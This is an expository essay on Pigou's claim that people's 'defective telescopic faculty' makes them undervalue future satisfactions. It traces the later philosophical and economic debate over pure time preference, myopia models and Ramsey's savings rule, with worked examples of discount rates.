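# Pigou's "defective telescopic faculty" and the case against discounting future welfare

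## What Pigou argued in The Economics of Welfare

Arthur Cecil Pigou (1877–1959) was a British economist who held the chair of political economy at Cambridge from 1908 to 1943 and did much to found welfare economics, the study of how economic arrangements affect people's well-being. In *The Economics of Welfare*, published in 1920 and revised three times, he argued that people want a future satisfaction less than an equal present one because their "telescopic faculty is defective", meaning that they see the future "on a diminished scale". As a result, they save too little and use up natural resources too fast. Pigou concluded that the state should to some degree protect the interests of later generations.

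In economics, discounting means giving a benefit less weight because it lies in the future. Pigou's few pages on the subject are part of a long dispute over when discounting is justified. That dispute now includes climate policy and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, or the chief one.

Pigou's earlier treatise, *Wealth and Welfare* (1912), did not mention the defective telescopic faculty. In *Good, Economic Welfare, and the National Dividend*, Aldrich (2023) traces the underlying distinction, between how strongly a person wants a thing and how much satisfaction it yields, from a 1903 article through the 1912 book, and identifies the telescopic faculty as a new topic in 1920. Pigou did take one relevant step in 1912, when he treated a person's economic welfare as the sum of what each moment contributes and used that sum to argue that a steady national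 income does more good than an erratic one. The table of contents of *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) outlines his whole argument about the future: the gap between desire and satisfaction seldom matters, but it matters a great deal for choices between the present and the distant future, and together with human mortality it points towards state action. The chapter, "Desires and Satisfactions", had six sections in 1920 and seven in the fourth edition of 1932. In his 1928 preface, Pigou did not list it among the chapters he had added or rewritten for the third edition.

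### Three reasons to discount

People may give a future benefit less weight because it may never come, because the people who receive it may be richer, or merely because it comes later. Pigou's phrase "defective telescopic faculty" refers only to the third reason.

One reason to give a future benefit less weight is the risk that it never comes. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk used the example of a lottery in *The Positive Theory of Capital*, published in German in 1889. People value a ticket with one chance in ten of winning £100 at perhaps £10. No single ticket pays £10, but the average over many tickets is about that much. The same reasoning applies to the chance that the beneficiaries will not exist. The hazard rate, h, is that chance in any one year. If h were 1 per cent, the probability that anyone would exist to enjoy a benefit a century away would be 0.99^100, or about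 37 per cent, so a careful planner would give the benefit about 37 per cent of its full weight.

Pigou did accept what *The Economics of Welfare* calls the old "law of diminishing utility", that a pound meets more urgent wants in a poor household than in a rich one. Aldrich recounts that Pigou had given a formula for this in a 1904 article. A person with income x gets satisfaction y = K log(x/A), where A is the income that just buys the necessaries of life and K is a constant. One more pound then adds about K/x, so doubling someone's income halves the satisfaction they get from the next pound. Pigou estimated that a pound taken from the average man and given to the average landlord would bring the landlord one-fifth of the satisfaction that the other man lost, which on this formula means that the landlord had five times the income.

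The landlord example also gives a reason to discount goods that go to richer descendants. If people in fifty years have twice our income, an extra pound's worth of goods will give them half the satisfaction it would give us. Economists write η (eta) for how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. In Pigou's formula η is 1, so when income rises by 1 per cent, an extra pound loses about 1 per cent of its value. A given amount of satisfaction still counts in full, whoever has it and whenever they have it. Economists therefore use a separate consumption discount rate, r, for the yearly rate at which extra goods, as opposed to welfare, get less weight.

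The law of diminishing utility can also give later people's goods more weight than ours, if those people will be worse supplied than we are. Böhm-Bawerk described a brewer who buys ice in January for delivery in July and values it by how scarce ice will be in summer, not by how plentiful it is in winter. Robinson, in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, calls what we leave to posterity an ambiguous legacy because it includes capital and knowledge that will let our heirs live more comfortably, but also depleted resources and toxic waste.

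Pure time preference is wanting a later satisfaction less even when there is no risk and no difference in wealth. Its rate, ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which welfare gets less weight only because it comes later. Pigou isolates this preference by comparing satisfactions that are "perfectly certain to occur", which rules out risk, and by stressing that he means satisfactions and not the objects that yield them, which rules out differences in wealth.

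Other economists had written about how people value the future before Pigou. Böhm-Bawerk credited William Stanley Jevons, whose *Theory of Political Economy* came out in 1871, with being the first to treat the subject by itself, though he thought Jevons hadn't got far. Böhm-Bawerk wanted to explain why interest exists, and his central proposition was that present goods are as a rule worth more than future goods of the same kind and number. He kept risk out of that proposition. He also observed that to provide for the future, a person has to imagine both what he will want and what his present measures will have produced by then, and he thought that even the most advanced peoples did this imperfectly. Pigou's "defective telescopic faculty" resembles this weak imagination, but Pigou was concerned with the welfare lost because of it rather than with explaining interest.

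### The defective telescope

Pigou's argument about the future starts from a problem of measurement. He had defined economic welfare as the satisfactions that can be related to a money measure. But what a person will pay for a thing measures how much he desires it, and only indirectly how much satisfaction he will get from it. If he offers £2 for one thing and £1 for another, we can infer that the first will satisfy him twice as much only if his desires are proportional to the satisfactions. Economists had obscured this distinction by using "utility" for both, so Pigou proposed "desiredness" for the strength of the desire.

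Pigou took the warning from Henry Sidgwick, the Cambridge moral philosopher, who had written that he did not judge pleasures greater or less exactly in proportion to how strongly they moved him to pursue them. Pigou quoted the remark again in 1951, in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*. It matters in theory because economists who compare taxes or monopolies by their effect on consumer's surplus (the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay) assume that willingness to pay tracks satisfaction. Pigou thought the assumption did little harm in practice, because people want food and clothing as a means to satisfaction, and roughly in proportion to the satisfaction they expect. But he allowed "one very important exception", people's attitude to the future.

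Pigou says that nearly everybody prefers a present pleasure to an equal future one, even when the future one is certain. He gives two arguments for attributing this preference to a defective "telescopic faculty" that makes future pleasures look smaller than they are. First, the preference cannot reflect a real difference in size, since it is self-contradictory to say that a present pleasure is larger than a future pleasure of the same magnitude. Second, past pleasures shrink in the same way, once we allow for our tendency to forget unpleasant incidents. If pleasures look smaller at a distance in either direction, distance must be what makes them look smaller. Pigou says that this proves his explanation, but he offers no evidence beyond the reader's own experience. Psychologists later tested it.

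The argument from size is correct but insufficient for Pigou's case. It shows that the preference cannot be justified by the present pleasure being bigger. It does not show whether a person who prefers the present misjudges the size of the future pleasure, or judges it correctly and cares about it less. Pigou's text is unclear on this point. At the start of the chapter, he says that desire can fail to match satisfaction even when nobody's expectations are mistaken, but two pages later his telescope metaphor suggests that people misjudge future pleasures.

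Pigou also answers the objection that making a man put off his consumption until next year hurts him by frustrating his wishes. He agrees that it does, but says that next year the man will prefer consuming then to having consumed already, and that wish will be met. The frustration and the gratification cancel out, so the postponed pleasure keeps its full value. The reply depends on the man's bias moving with him, so that he always favours the current year, and on his being alive next year to benefit.

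Pigou gives the example of a person who discounts future satisfactions that are sure to come at 5 per cent a year. If he saw clearly, he would keep working for next year, or for a year ten years off, until the last bit of effort yielded as much satisfaction then as it would yield now. Instead, he works for next year only as long as that effort yields at least 1.05 times as much, and for ten years ahead only as long as it yields at least 1.05^10, or about 1.63, times as much. He will pass up an effort that would bring him 1.6 units of satisfaction in ten years for one that brings him a single unit now, so he ends up with less satisfaction over his life. Pigou calls this preference for the present "wholly irrational". People devote too little effort to the near future relative to the present, and too little to the remote future relative to the near future, so their total satisfaction is much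 smaller than it would be if they wanted equal satisfactions equally.

The required multiple would be about 11.5 at fifty years and about 131 at a century. The person is usually dead by then, and Pigou makes a separate argument about benefits that arrive after death.

### Fruits that go to someone else

People die, so the fruits of long-term work and saving often go to others. A man who plants an oak wood may care about the next owner almost as much as about himself if she is his daughter, but scarcely at all if the next owner is remote from him in blood or in time. Pigou points out that this weaker concern for others would hold back investment even if we desired all our own satisfactions equally, whatever their date. The effect grows with the interval, since every added year raises the chance that the investor and his children, relatives and friends will all have died before the returns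 arrive.

The planter may see the distant satisfaction at its true size and still not plant, because the satisfaction will not be his. Correcting the telescopic faculty would therefore not solve this problem. The hazard rate does not explain it either, since the wood does grow and somebody enjoys it.

Pigou saw the stock exchange as a partial remedy. Suppose £100 invested now will grow at 5 per cent compound interest for fifty years, to about £1,147. The original investor can sell his claim after one year for £105, the buyer can sell it a year later at a 5 per cent gain, and so on. No holder has to wait more than a year or care who is alive at the end. But Pigou thought the device had a very narrow use. It does not work for planting a forest or draining one's own estate, which he took to be private undertakings, and even a company's investors cannot count on a ready market for shares that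 pay no dividend for decades. Even a perfect market would not correct the defective telescopic faculty, because each holder would still demand his 5 per cent, including whatever part of it he asks for because he undervalues next year.

The two causes need different defences. With a defective telescopic faculty, a person's own choices leave him worse off within his own life. With mortality, the person who chooses may lose nothing, and a loss appears only when someone adds up everyone's satisfactions, including those of unborn people, and counts them equally. Pigou adds them up this way when he writes of the "sum total of economic satisfaction" across generations, but he does not argue for doing so in the chapter. Collard (1996), in *Pigou and Future Generations*, reads Pigou as holding that future and present people should be treated equally, and lists the telescopic faculty, mortality and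 weak linkages over time as his reasons for expecting too little investment. Frank Ramsey, a younger Cambridge colleague, stated the underlying ethical principle bluntly in 1928.

### Forests, coal seams and taxes

Pigou says the damage occurs because people create too little capital and run down what exists. The effect is greatest when an action and its result are far apart in time. He quotes the statistician Robert Giffen on a tunnel between Ireland and Great Britain, which would greatly benefit the community but was unlikely to repay its builder within any short period. Investment in forests and waterworks is held back for the same reason.

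Pigou argued that people waste natural resources in two ways. Sometimes they destroy more than they gain. Miners rush to extract the best coal by methods that permanently bury the poorer seams, fishermen ignore breeding seasons until a species is in danger, and farmers exhaust the soil. In other cases people obtain at least as much as they destroy, but one generation uses up for trivial purposes what a later one will need badly. Pigou's example is the fast liner, which burns enormous quantities of coal to save an hour on the way to New York and may prevent one of our descendants from making the crossing at all.

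Some of these cases can arise without a defective telescopic faculty, or even indifference to descendants. A fisherman with perfect foresight would still have reason to overfish, because the next boat could take any breeding stock he spared. Pigou recognises such causes elsewhere in the book, where he explains that tenants neglect improvements to the land because their leases give the benefit to somebody else, and he proposes secure tenure as the cure (O'Donnell, *Pigou*, 1979). Worn-out soil may therefore be the result of a bad lease. The fast liner is a clearer example, because its passengers get what they pay for and the harm falls only on people who come later.

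Pigou argues that because people already save too little, any government measure that discourages saving further reduces economic welfare, unless it makes up for this by improving the distribution of income. Property taxes and death duties fall more heavily on saving than on spending. The English income tax does too, though less obviously, because it takes a share of what a man earns and then, if he saves the rest, a share of the interest. A tax of one-fifth on interest, for instance, cuts a 5 per cent return to 4 per cent, so someone who will save only for a 5 per cent return will no longer save.

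Pigou lists some remedies that "deserve to be carefully weighed": exempting saved income from income tax, balancing property taxes with heavy taxes on important items of expenditure, and exempting recent improvements from local rates. He does not press for them, because fairness between rich and poor and the practical demands of raising revenue may oblige a government to keep taxes that discourage saving, even though it knows this effect is bad in itself.

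### How far the state should go

Finally, Pigou argues for encouraging saving as well as removing what discourages it. He thinks economic welfare would rise if saving received "some rightly chosen degree" of favour. He describes government as "trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens", with a clear duty to protect exhaustible resources from reckless use, by legislation if need be. He cites the American conservation movement as a sign of how widely people shared this conviction. Sidgwick had already made part of this argument, and O'Donnell quotes him on the government's duty to stop private users from wasting the bounties of nature.

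Pigou gives the state limited powers as trustee in this passage. He writes that it should protect the future "in some degree" from our irrational discounting and from our preference for ourselves over our descendants. He calls only the discounting irrational. He also says that nobody wants the state to make citizens treat a given amount of objective wealth as equally important now and later, because production is uncertain and nations, and eventually the human race, will perish. Here Pigou accepts discounting for risk, including the risk of extinction, but rejects discounting something merely because it comes later. He does not mention that later generations may be richer, although his own law of diminishing utility would make that a further reason to give their goods less weight.

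Pigou is also much surer about forbidding waste than about directing investment. He considers defending coal and fish stocks a plain duty. He finds it harder to decide whether the state should use taxes, loans or guaranteed interest to push money into projects that private business avoids. He sees a valid case for doing so, especially where returns will take many years to appear, "if we assume adequate competence on the part of governments". He was cautious about that assumption. O'Donnell finds that he expected a considerable gap between the ideal and the actual in state control of monopolies, and by 1939 Pigou was writing that such questions could be settled only case by case.

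His final warning is that making people save more may lead them to work less. If a man who now invests a tenth of his income chose to invest half, economic welfare would rise. It would not necessarily rise if a law forced him to invest half, or if taxes and bounties induced him to. He would still be free to decide how many hours he works, and if he could no longer spend most of his earnings as he likes, he might choose to earn less. There would then be less to invest as well as less to consume, and the people the government meant to help might inherit no more than before.

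## Is preferring the present a mistake that the state may correct?

Pigou's argument leaves open whether a person who prefers the present misjudges the future or cares about it less, and the case for state intervention depends on which is true. If he underestimates how much he will enjoy next year's holiday, someone who judges it more accurately can correct him. If he knows he will enjoy it exactly as much as this year's and still prefers this year's, information will not change his mind, and a government that makes him wait is overriding his preference.

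Whether preferring the present is a mistake depends on what we mean by welfare. Pigou counted satisfactions, so a man who takes one unit now instead of 1.6 units in ten years has lost 0.6, even if he preferred the earlier unit. Others measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) argues that, on this view, we can't dismiss a person's preference for the present just because he can't justify it. A basketball fan can't justify caring about the Knicks either, and we still count it as good for him when his preference is satisfied.

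### Can impatience be irrational?

Philosophers who side with Pigou mostly argue that it is arbitrary to care about when something happens. Sidgwick wrote that his feelings next year should matter to him as much as his feelings next minute, if he could be equally sure of them. John Rawls held that a mere difference in time gives no rational reason to care more or less about something. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, sets out this argument and rejects it.

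Callender gives the example of a person who can go to the opera either this month or next month, with everything else equal. She feels like going this month and has no reason for her preference, but she has to pick one, and it seems harsh to call her irrational. Callender concludes that a date can be a permissible basis for a preference even if it isn't a reason for one. But the opera-goer gives up nothing by going early, whereas Pigou's man gives up more than a third of the satisfaction he could have had. Even if a date is an acceptable basis for choosing between equally good options, it doesn't follow that it is an acceptable basis for choosing a worse one.

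Callender also doubts that we can separate a preference about time from preferences about the changes that come with time. As years pass, people age, change their tastes and get closer to death. To find a pure time preference, we would have to imagine someto whom none of this happens, and Callender sees little reason why the right attitude for such a being should guide us. He compares time with space. People care how far they live from a rubbish dump or a hiking trail, but nobody looks for a "pure" preference about distance separate from their feelings about smells, noise and roads.

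*‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* replies that the argument from arbitrariness does not assume that pure time preferences exist. This seems right. A rule against caring about dates for their own sake can be correct even if nobody breaks it. People who discount would then only have to say what else they are discounting for, and Pigou accepted some of the likely answers, such as the risk that the benefit never arrives. Callender's doubt is a stronger objection to Pigou's factual claim that nearly everybody prefers a present pleasure to an equal and certain future one, because we can't observe how common the preference is if we can't isolate it.

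In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested a reason for discounting that doesn't depend on risk. He argued that people have special reason to care about their future selves partly because many of their memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits will survive. Fewer will survive after thirty years than after one, and Parfit thought this weaker connection, rather than the delay itself, could make it rational to care less about the more distant self.

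Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, replies that a person who followed this advice could be led into trades that leave her worse off. Some connections, such as everyday memories, fade faster than others, such as character traits, so she loses more of them over a near delay than over an equally long remote one. In Ahmed's deliberately extreme example, Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday both days are some way off, so she is fairly patient about the gap between them and willingly gives up 20 units on Wednesday for an extra 30 on Thursday. By Tuesday, Wednesday is close and she has become impatient, so she willingly gives up 40 units on Thursday for an extra 10 on Wednesday. The two trades leave her with 50 units on each day instead of 60.

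Pigou's man avoids this trap because he discounts at 5 per cent a year however far ahead he looks, and the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that people who discount at a constant rate stick to their plans. Callender doubts that even Alice is irrational, since she loses only if she meets a trader who knows in advance how her preferences will change. The case against constant discounting therefore has to rest on Pigou's own complaint that it leaves people with less satisfaction over their lives.

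### Patient people with poor foresight

Some apparent impatience may be a problem of foresight. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson 2017, revised 2022) quotes Pigou's remark about the telescopic faculty and presents a mathematical model of people who foresee the future poorly. These people are perfectly patient, giving a unit of welfare the same weight at every date, but they have to guess how much welfare a future event will bring.

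Suppose a woman wants to estimate how good an event t years away will be. She imagines it, and her impression equals the true value plus a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. She also knows the average value of such events and how much their values vary. Her best estimate starts at the average and moves towards her impression by a fraction that Gabaix and Laibson call D. This fraction is close to 1 if her impressions are reliable and close to 0 if they are mostly noise.

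The exact fraction depends on two variances (a variance is a measure of spread): that of the errors in her impressions, and that of the true values of such events. D is 1 divided by 1 plus the ratio of the error variance to the true variance. Gabaix and Laibson pay particular attention to the case in which the error variance grows in proportion to the time ahead. If the ratio is α for an event one year away, it is αt for an event t years away, which gives

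D(t) = 1/(1 + αt).

If α is 0.1, the ratio reaches 1 at ten years, so her impression deserves as much weight as the average and D is one half. D falls to one sixth at fifty years and one eleventh at a hundred. Pigou's man, discounting at a steady 5 per cent, would give a benefit about 61 per cent of its weight at ten years but less than 1 per cent at a hundred. Poor foresight therefore looks like strong impatience about the next few years and much weaker impatience about the remote future. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting, and experimenters often find something like it.

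When events of a given kind are worth zero on average, her typical estimate is D times the true value, and anyone watching her choices would think she discounts the future. But when the average isn't zero, her estimates shrink towards that average. The table gives the typical estimate of an event ten years away, with α at 0.1.

| True value | Estimate if such events average 0 | Estimate if such events average 1 |
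|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The middle column shows Pigou's "diminished scale". In the right-hand column, a very good event still looks smaller than it is, but a dull one looks better from a distance and a mildly unpleasant one looks harmless. Gabaix and Laibson think the average value of events will often be close to zero, because good and bad events are both common and even a pleasant event means giving something else up. Pigou may therefore have described the usual case. But a government can't assume that people undervalue every future benefit, since they will overvalue the ones that turn out worse than usual.

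The model also covers harms that people fail to avoid. Gabaix and Laibson describe a driver who sees a distant pothole. Hitting it would leave her 4 units worse off and swerving would leave her 2 units worse off. But most potholes are small and she can't see this one well, so she typically estimates the damage at 1.3 and drives on. She misjudges the pothole while caring fully about the future, though we might conclude from her choice that she cares too little about it.

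Pigou claimed that people prefer a present pleasure to an equal future one even when the future one is certain. People in Gabaix and Laibson's model would stop discounting as soon as they knew the future pleasure was certain and equal. This gives a way to tell poor foresight from a real preference for the present, because information, experience and time to think should make a poor forecaster more patient but should not change a real preference.

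Gabaix and Laibson cite considerable evidence that patience changes in this way. In an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, people divided a laborious task between the present and a later date, and those who had to wait an hour before deciding chose more patiently. Blanchard and Hayden found that monkeys discounted rewards by about 10 per cent per second in an abstract task on a screen, but hardly at all when the same choice resembled foraging. When Liebman and Luttmer taught older American workers how much their public pension would grow if they claimed it later, the proportion working a year later rose by four percentage points.

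These results suggest that part of what looks like impatience is poor foresight, but they don't suggest that all of it is. The pension lesson, for instance, taught people the rules of the scheme rather than helping them imagine how old age will feel. Gabaix and Laibson expect genuine time preference to operate alongside poor foresight, and left it out of their model to isolate the effect they were studying.

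They conclude that the part of discounting that comes from poor foresight has no "normative import". People's choices suggest that they care less about the future than they do, so a planner has no reason to copy those choices. The natural remedy is to help people foresee better, as the pension lesson did. Taking the decision away from them is harder to justify, because the woman in the model already makes the best estimate she can from what she knows, and officials will improve on it only if they can see further.

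### Does the past shrink too?

Pigou thought he could prove that the telescopic faculty was at fault, because past pleasures shrink in "exactly" the same way as future ones. Blurred memory could produce a similar pattern. Gabaix and Laibson cite earlier work by Commons and colleagues, who assumed that memories are noisy and derived a hyperbolic curve for recall much like the one for foresight.

People's attitudes to the past and the future seem asymmetrical. *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* (Callender 2022) discusses thought experiments in which Parfit asked people to compare past and future pain. Many would rather have had a much greater pain in the past than have a small one still to come. They can feel this way even if they remember the past pain accurately, because they are glad it is over. Callender notes that a headache matters less to us as soon as it ends, whereas a future headache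 matters gradually less the further away we imagine it. He finds it unclear from introspection whether we care less about a headache from two years ago than about one from last year.

The psychologists Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson also reported in 2008 that people value past and future events differently, and Lee and colleagues found in 2020 that the preference for having pain in the past is weaker than philosophers had often supposed. Neither finding fits Pigou's claim that past and future pleasures diminish in "exactly" the same way. Even a perfect match would not have proved his explanation, because the same pattern would appear if people saw the past and future accurately but cared less about events the further they were from the present.

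### Whose preferences should count?

If some impatience is a real preference, the state needs a different justification for acting against it. Pigou had one because he cared about satisfaction, not desire. Most economists later gave it up. Robinson traces the change to the 1930s and 1940s, when economists came to doubt that they could compare different people's satisfactions and began to treat people's choices as the measure of what was good for them. After that, they could no longer say that a desire was out of proportion to the satisfaction it brings.

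*The Social Discount Rate* (Caplin and Leahy, 2000) quotes Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz as typical of the economics profession. In a 1970 book on public investment, Arrow and Kurz argued that if we broadly accept "the revealed preference of individuals", meaning what their choices show they want, in choices among today's goods, we have little reason to ignore it in choices about time. Economists don't usually tell a man who buys beer instead of books that he has misjudged his own good, and Arrow and Kurz saw little reason to treat him differently when he buys beer this year instead of next year.

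Stephen Marglin made a political version of the objection in 1963. Robinson reports that he called Pigou's attitude "authoritarian" and held that a democracy must base its policy only on the time preferences of individuals. Marglin thought that people want a lower discount rate for public projects than for their private purchases, so the state need not copy the market rate. Caplin and Leahy explain how this can happen. A citizen may care somewhat about everyone's future, but if he alone saves more, he bears the whole cost and hardly helps anyone else. He may still vote for a law that makes everyone save more than he would on his own, because he gets the satisfaction of seeing everyone better provided for. A government could therefore do more for the future than the market does while following its citizens' present wishes, and without calling anyone irrational.

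Robinson also collects several replies to the charge of authoritarianism. Rawls argued that a person can think the majority wrong about saving and remain a democrat, so long as he doesn't want to replace democracy. Robert Goodin wrote that public policy has no more reason to reflect people's impatience than to reflect their trouble with large numbers. This comparison assumes that impatience is a defect, which is the point in dispute. John Broome's argument doesn't need that assumption. He held that liberal principles protect people's right to make their own choices but don't imply that those choices are good for them. When the government has to decide anyway, for instance how durable to make a public dam, picking what is best for the people affected takes no choice away from anyone. This argument works well for public investment, but it doesn't justify interfering with how people spend their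 own money.

In response to Arrow and Kurz, Caplin and Leahy accept that preferences are what count but ask why only today's should. They take up Pigou's remark that a man who has to postpone his pleasure is frustrated this year but will be glad next year. In their model, each year's self has its own view of how the man's whole life should go, and a fair planner takes all of these views into account. They say that economists who consult only the present self accept a "dictatorship of the present".

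Suppose a man lives for two years. His first-year self gives the first year's welfare a weight of 1 and the second year's a weight of 0.9. His second-year self gives the second year a weight of 1 and the first year 0.9. If a planner adds the two views, each year gets 1.9 and the man's impatience cancels out. If the second-year self doesn't care about the past at all, the first year gets only 1 while the second still gets 1.9, so the planner should favour the second year.

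The two selves would agree only if next year's self gave the past year 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the weight it gave its own. By the same rule, a thirty-year-old would care roughly 17 times as much about an apple he ate at three as about one he could eat today. Caplin and Leahy find this absurd, and conclude that people's preferences about their own lives must change as time passes. Their evidence that people discount the past comes mostly from introspection, but their main conclusion doesn't depend on how strongly people do so. Even if next year's self cared equally about both years, the totals would be 2 for this year and 1.9 for next year, so the planner would still discount less than the man does now.

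Giving every self an equal say does not always give every year equal weight. If a life lasts three years and each self gives a weight of 1 to its own year, 0.9 to a year one year away and 0.81 to a year two years away, the first and last years get 2.71 each. The middle year gets 2.8, because it is never more than a year away from any self. If the selves ignore the past, the totals rise from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71. To reach Pigou's equal weights in that case, the planner has to give the later selves much less say than the present one. If the person discounts at 5 per cent, each later self needs only about a twentieth of the present self's say. A planner who gives the later selves even a little say will therefore come close to Pigou's position.

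We may doubt that a man's later opinion of last year's dinner should count, since he can no longer enjoy the dinner. Caplin and Leahy consider two answers. If people get pleasure from anticipation and memory, as Jevons believed, a dinner affects how they feel in other years too. If only the eating gives pleasure, the views of a person's earlier and later selves are judgements about how to distribute pleasure over a life, and the planner averages those judgements. In 1997 Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors proposed that a planner should ignore such judgements and consider only the pleasure people experience. That would return us to Pigou's approach, which also counted satisfactions.

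Caplin and Leahy would rather change the return on saving and let people decide for themselves than have officials decide for them, because they accept that real planners rarely know enough and often have aims of their own. The subsidy could be large. If saving pays 5 per cent and a man discounts next year at 5 per cent, the government would have to raise his return to about 10 per cent (1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025) for him to weigh this year against next as a patient person would at 5 per cent. Taxes on income and capital gains usually lower the return instead.

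These arguments concern a single person who will still be around to regret his own choices. A man who plants an oak wood for strangers won't be among the people who inherit it, so giving his future selves a say does nothing for them. Caplin and Leahy treat the claims of later generations as a separate question, closer to that of how to share income between people. Arrow and Kurz's appeal to preference is also much weaker when applied to later generations. As Marginal Revolution points out, we can respect one person's wish to have his own pleasures early, but when the costs fall on somebody else, there is no single person whose preference we would be satisfying.

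## Should welfare count equally whenever it occurs?

Pigou described a fault in how people see the future, and his younger colleague Frank Ramsey added a moral objection. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and said that it "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The remark about imagination repeats Pigou's diagnosis, but Ramsey's moral objection goes further because it also applies to people who see the future clearly and care less about it. The economist Roy Harrod was harsher still, describing pure time preference in *Towards a Dynamic Economics* (1948) as a "polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, 2019).

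The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta remarks in *Discounting climate change* (2008) that Ramsey's sentence expresses a belief and doesn't argue for it. Sidgwick had already argued that the time at which a man lives "cannot affect the value of his happiness from the universal point of view", meaning the point of view of someone who takes nobody's side. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995), Kenneth Arrow stated the idea as a rule that a moral judgement may treat people differently only because of some morally relevant property. Being born in 2150 is not such a property, but being rich is, since it affects how much good an extra pound will do.

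Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, surveys further arguments against discounting future welfare. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, that she would be slightly better off in the next, and that when she lives makes no difference to anyone else. The later life seems better, since it is better for Sarah and worse for nobody, but a planner with a positive ρ may rank it lower. Discounting also gives strange results for the past. At a ρ of 1 per cent, a death five centuries ago counts as about 145 times as bad as a death today.

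A planner can avoid that absurdity by discounting only what still lies ahead, but then his judgements change as time passes. Greaves imagines Ben, who takes 60 per cent off the value of a pleasure for each day he must wait, and nothing off past pleasures. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday, because he values the one at 0.4 and the two together at 0.32. By Wednesday he counts the pleasures of both days in full and wishes he had chosen the two doughnuts, which he could have predicted on Monday.

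Ramsey had earlier taken a different tone. In February 1925 he told the Apostles, a secret discussion society at Cambridge, that he drew his picture of the world in perspective, with human beings in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits. He applied the same perspective to time. The world would cool and everything would die, but that was a long way off, and "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". Arrow concludes that Ramsey accepted discounting when he was "in a less moral mode". Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, considers whether Ramsey had changed his mind by 1928 or was merely on his best behaviour for a journal, but prefers the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk gave Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the 1928 paper dealt with the rate a nation should use. This fits both texts, since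 Ramsey could discount the distant future himself without wanting a government to do the same.

### Ramsey's savings rule

Ramsey wanted to know how much of its income a nation should save if it gives every year's enjoyment the same weight. He assumed a community of constant size that lasts for ever and never loses its capital to wars or earthquakes. He also assumed that there is a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss. The nation should reach Bliss or get ever closer to it, but the faster it saves, the less it enjoys on the way. His rule is

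rate of saving × marginal utility of consumption = Bliss − present enjoyment,

where the marginal utility of consumption is the extra enjoyment from spending one more pound.

John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey a short way to reach this rule. Suppose the nation is saving £100 a year and decides to spend one of those pounds instead. It will then reach its year-end position, and every later one, about a hundredth of a year late. Through this delay, the nation loses a hundredth of a year's worth of the gap between Bliss and present enjoyment. It is saving the right amount when the enjoyment from spending the extra pound equals that loss.

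Ramsey illustrated the rule with a family that has £500 a year. On a scale he made up, spending £200 a year gives 3 units of enjoyment, £300 gives 4, £500 gives 5, and £5,000 gives 8, which is Bliss. If the family spends £200 and saves £300, it falls 5 units short of Bliss. One more pound of spending would add about a sixtieth of a unit, and 300 × 1/60 is also 5, so the family should save £300, or 60 per cent of its income. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than "anyone would normally suggest". The interest rate makes no difference to the answer unless it is zero. New inventions may raise the level of Bliss, which is a reason to save more, or make income easier to produce, which is a reason to save less.

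### How much would the present have to give up?

Many economists reject equal weights because the rule demands so much saving. To see where the demand comes from, we need an equation for r, the consumption discount rate. Over a year, extra goods lose a fraction ρ of their weight to pure time preference, a fraction h to the risk that nobody will be there to enjoy them, and about ηg because people will be richer, where g is the growth of consumption. When these numbers are small, we can add them:

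r = ρ + h + ηg.

If ρ is zero, h is 0.1 per cent, η is 1 and growth is 2 per cent, then r is 2.1 per cent. So a planner who counts everyone's welfare equally will still discount future goods.

Now suppose that capital always earns 4 per cent, however much of it there is. As long as this return exceeds r, saving another pound does more good than spending it. But more saving makes consumption grow faster, which raises r, so the planner should save more until r reaches 4 per cent. Consumption then grows at g = (r − ρ − h)/η. For wealth that earns r to grow at the same rate, people must save a share g/r of their income, which gives

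saving share = (r − ρ − h)/(ηr).

With r at 4 per cent and h at 0.1 per cent, the shares are as follows.

| Pure time preference | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 97.5% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| ρ = 1% | 72.5% | 36.3% | 24.2% |
| ρ = 2% | 47.5% | 23.8% | 15.8% |

Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, used the 97.5 per cent figure against the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change. He called the figure "patently absurd"; Britain was saving about 15 per cent of its income at the time. He blamed the review's choice of 1 for η. He had little objection to its rate of 0.1 per cent for ρ and h together, so he was not using the figure to argue against equal weights. When η is 1, a 1 per cent loss of income is equally bad for a pauper and a millionaire, so the planner keeps taking from the present to benefit descendants who will be far richer. Dasgupta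 later proposed an η of 2 to 3, or perhaps more.

The table shows that raising η from 1 to 2 reduces saving about as much as introducing a ρ of 2 per cent. But the two changes have opposite effects if later people will be poorer than we are. If consumption is falling by 1 per cent a year and η is 2, then with ρ and h at zero, r is −2 per cent, so later goods get extra weight. A positive ρ reduces that weight. Anyone who objects to making the poor save for the rich should therefore choose a higher η, since a higher ρ would also give less weight to later people who are poor.

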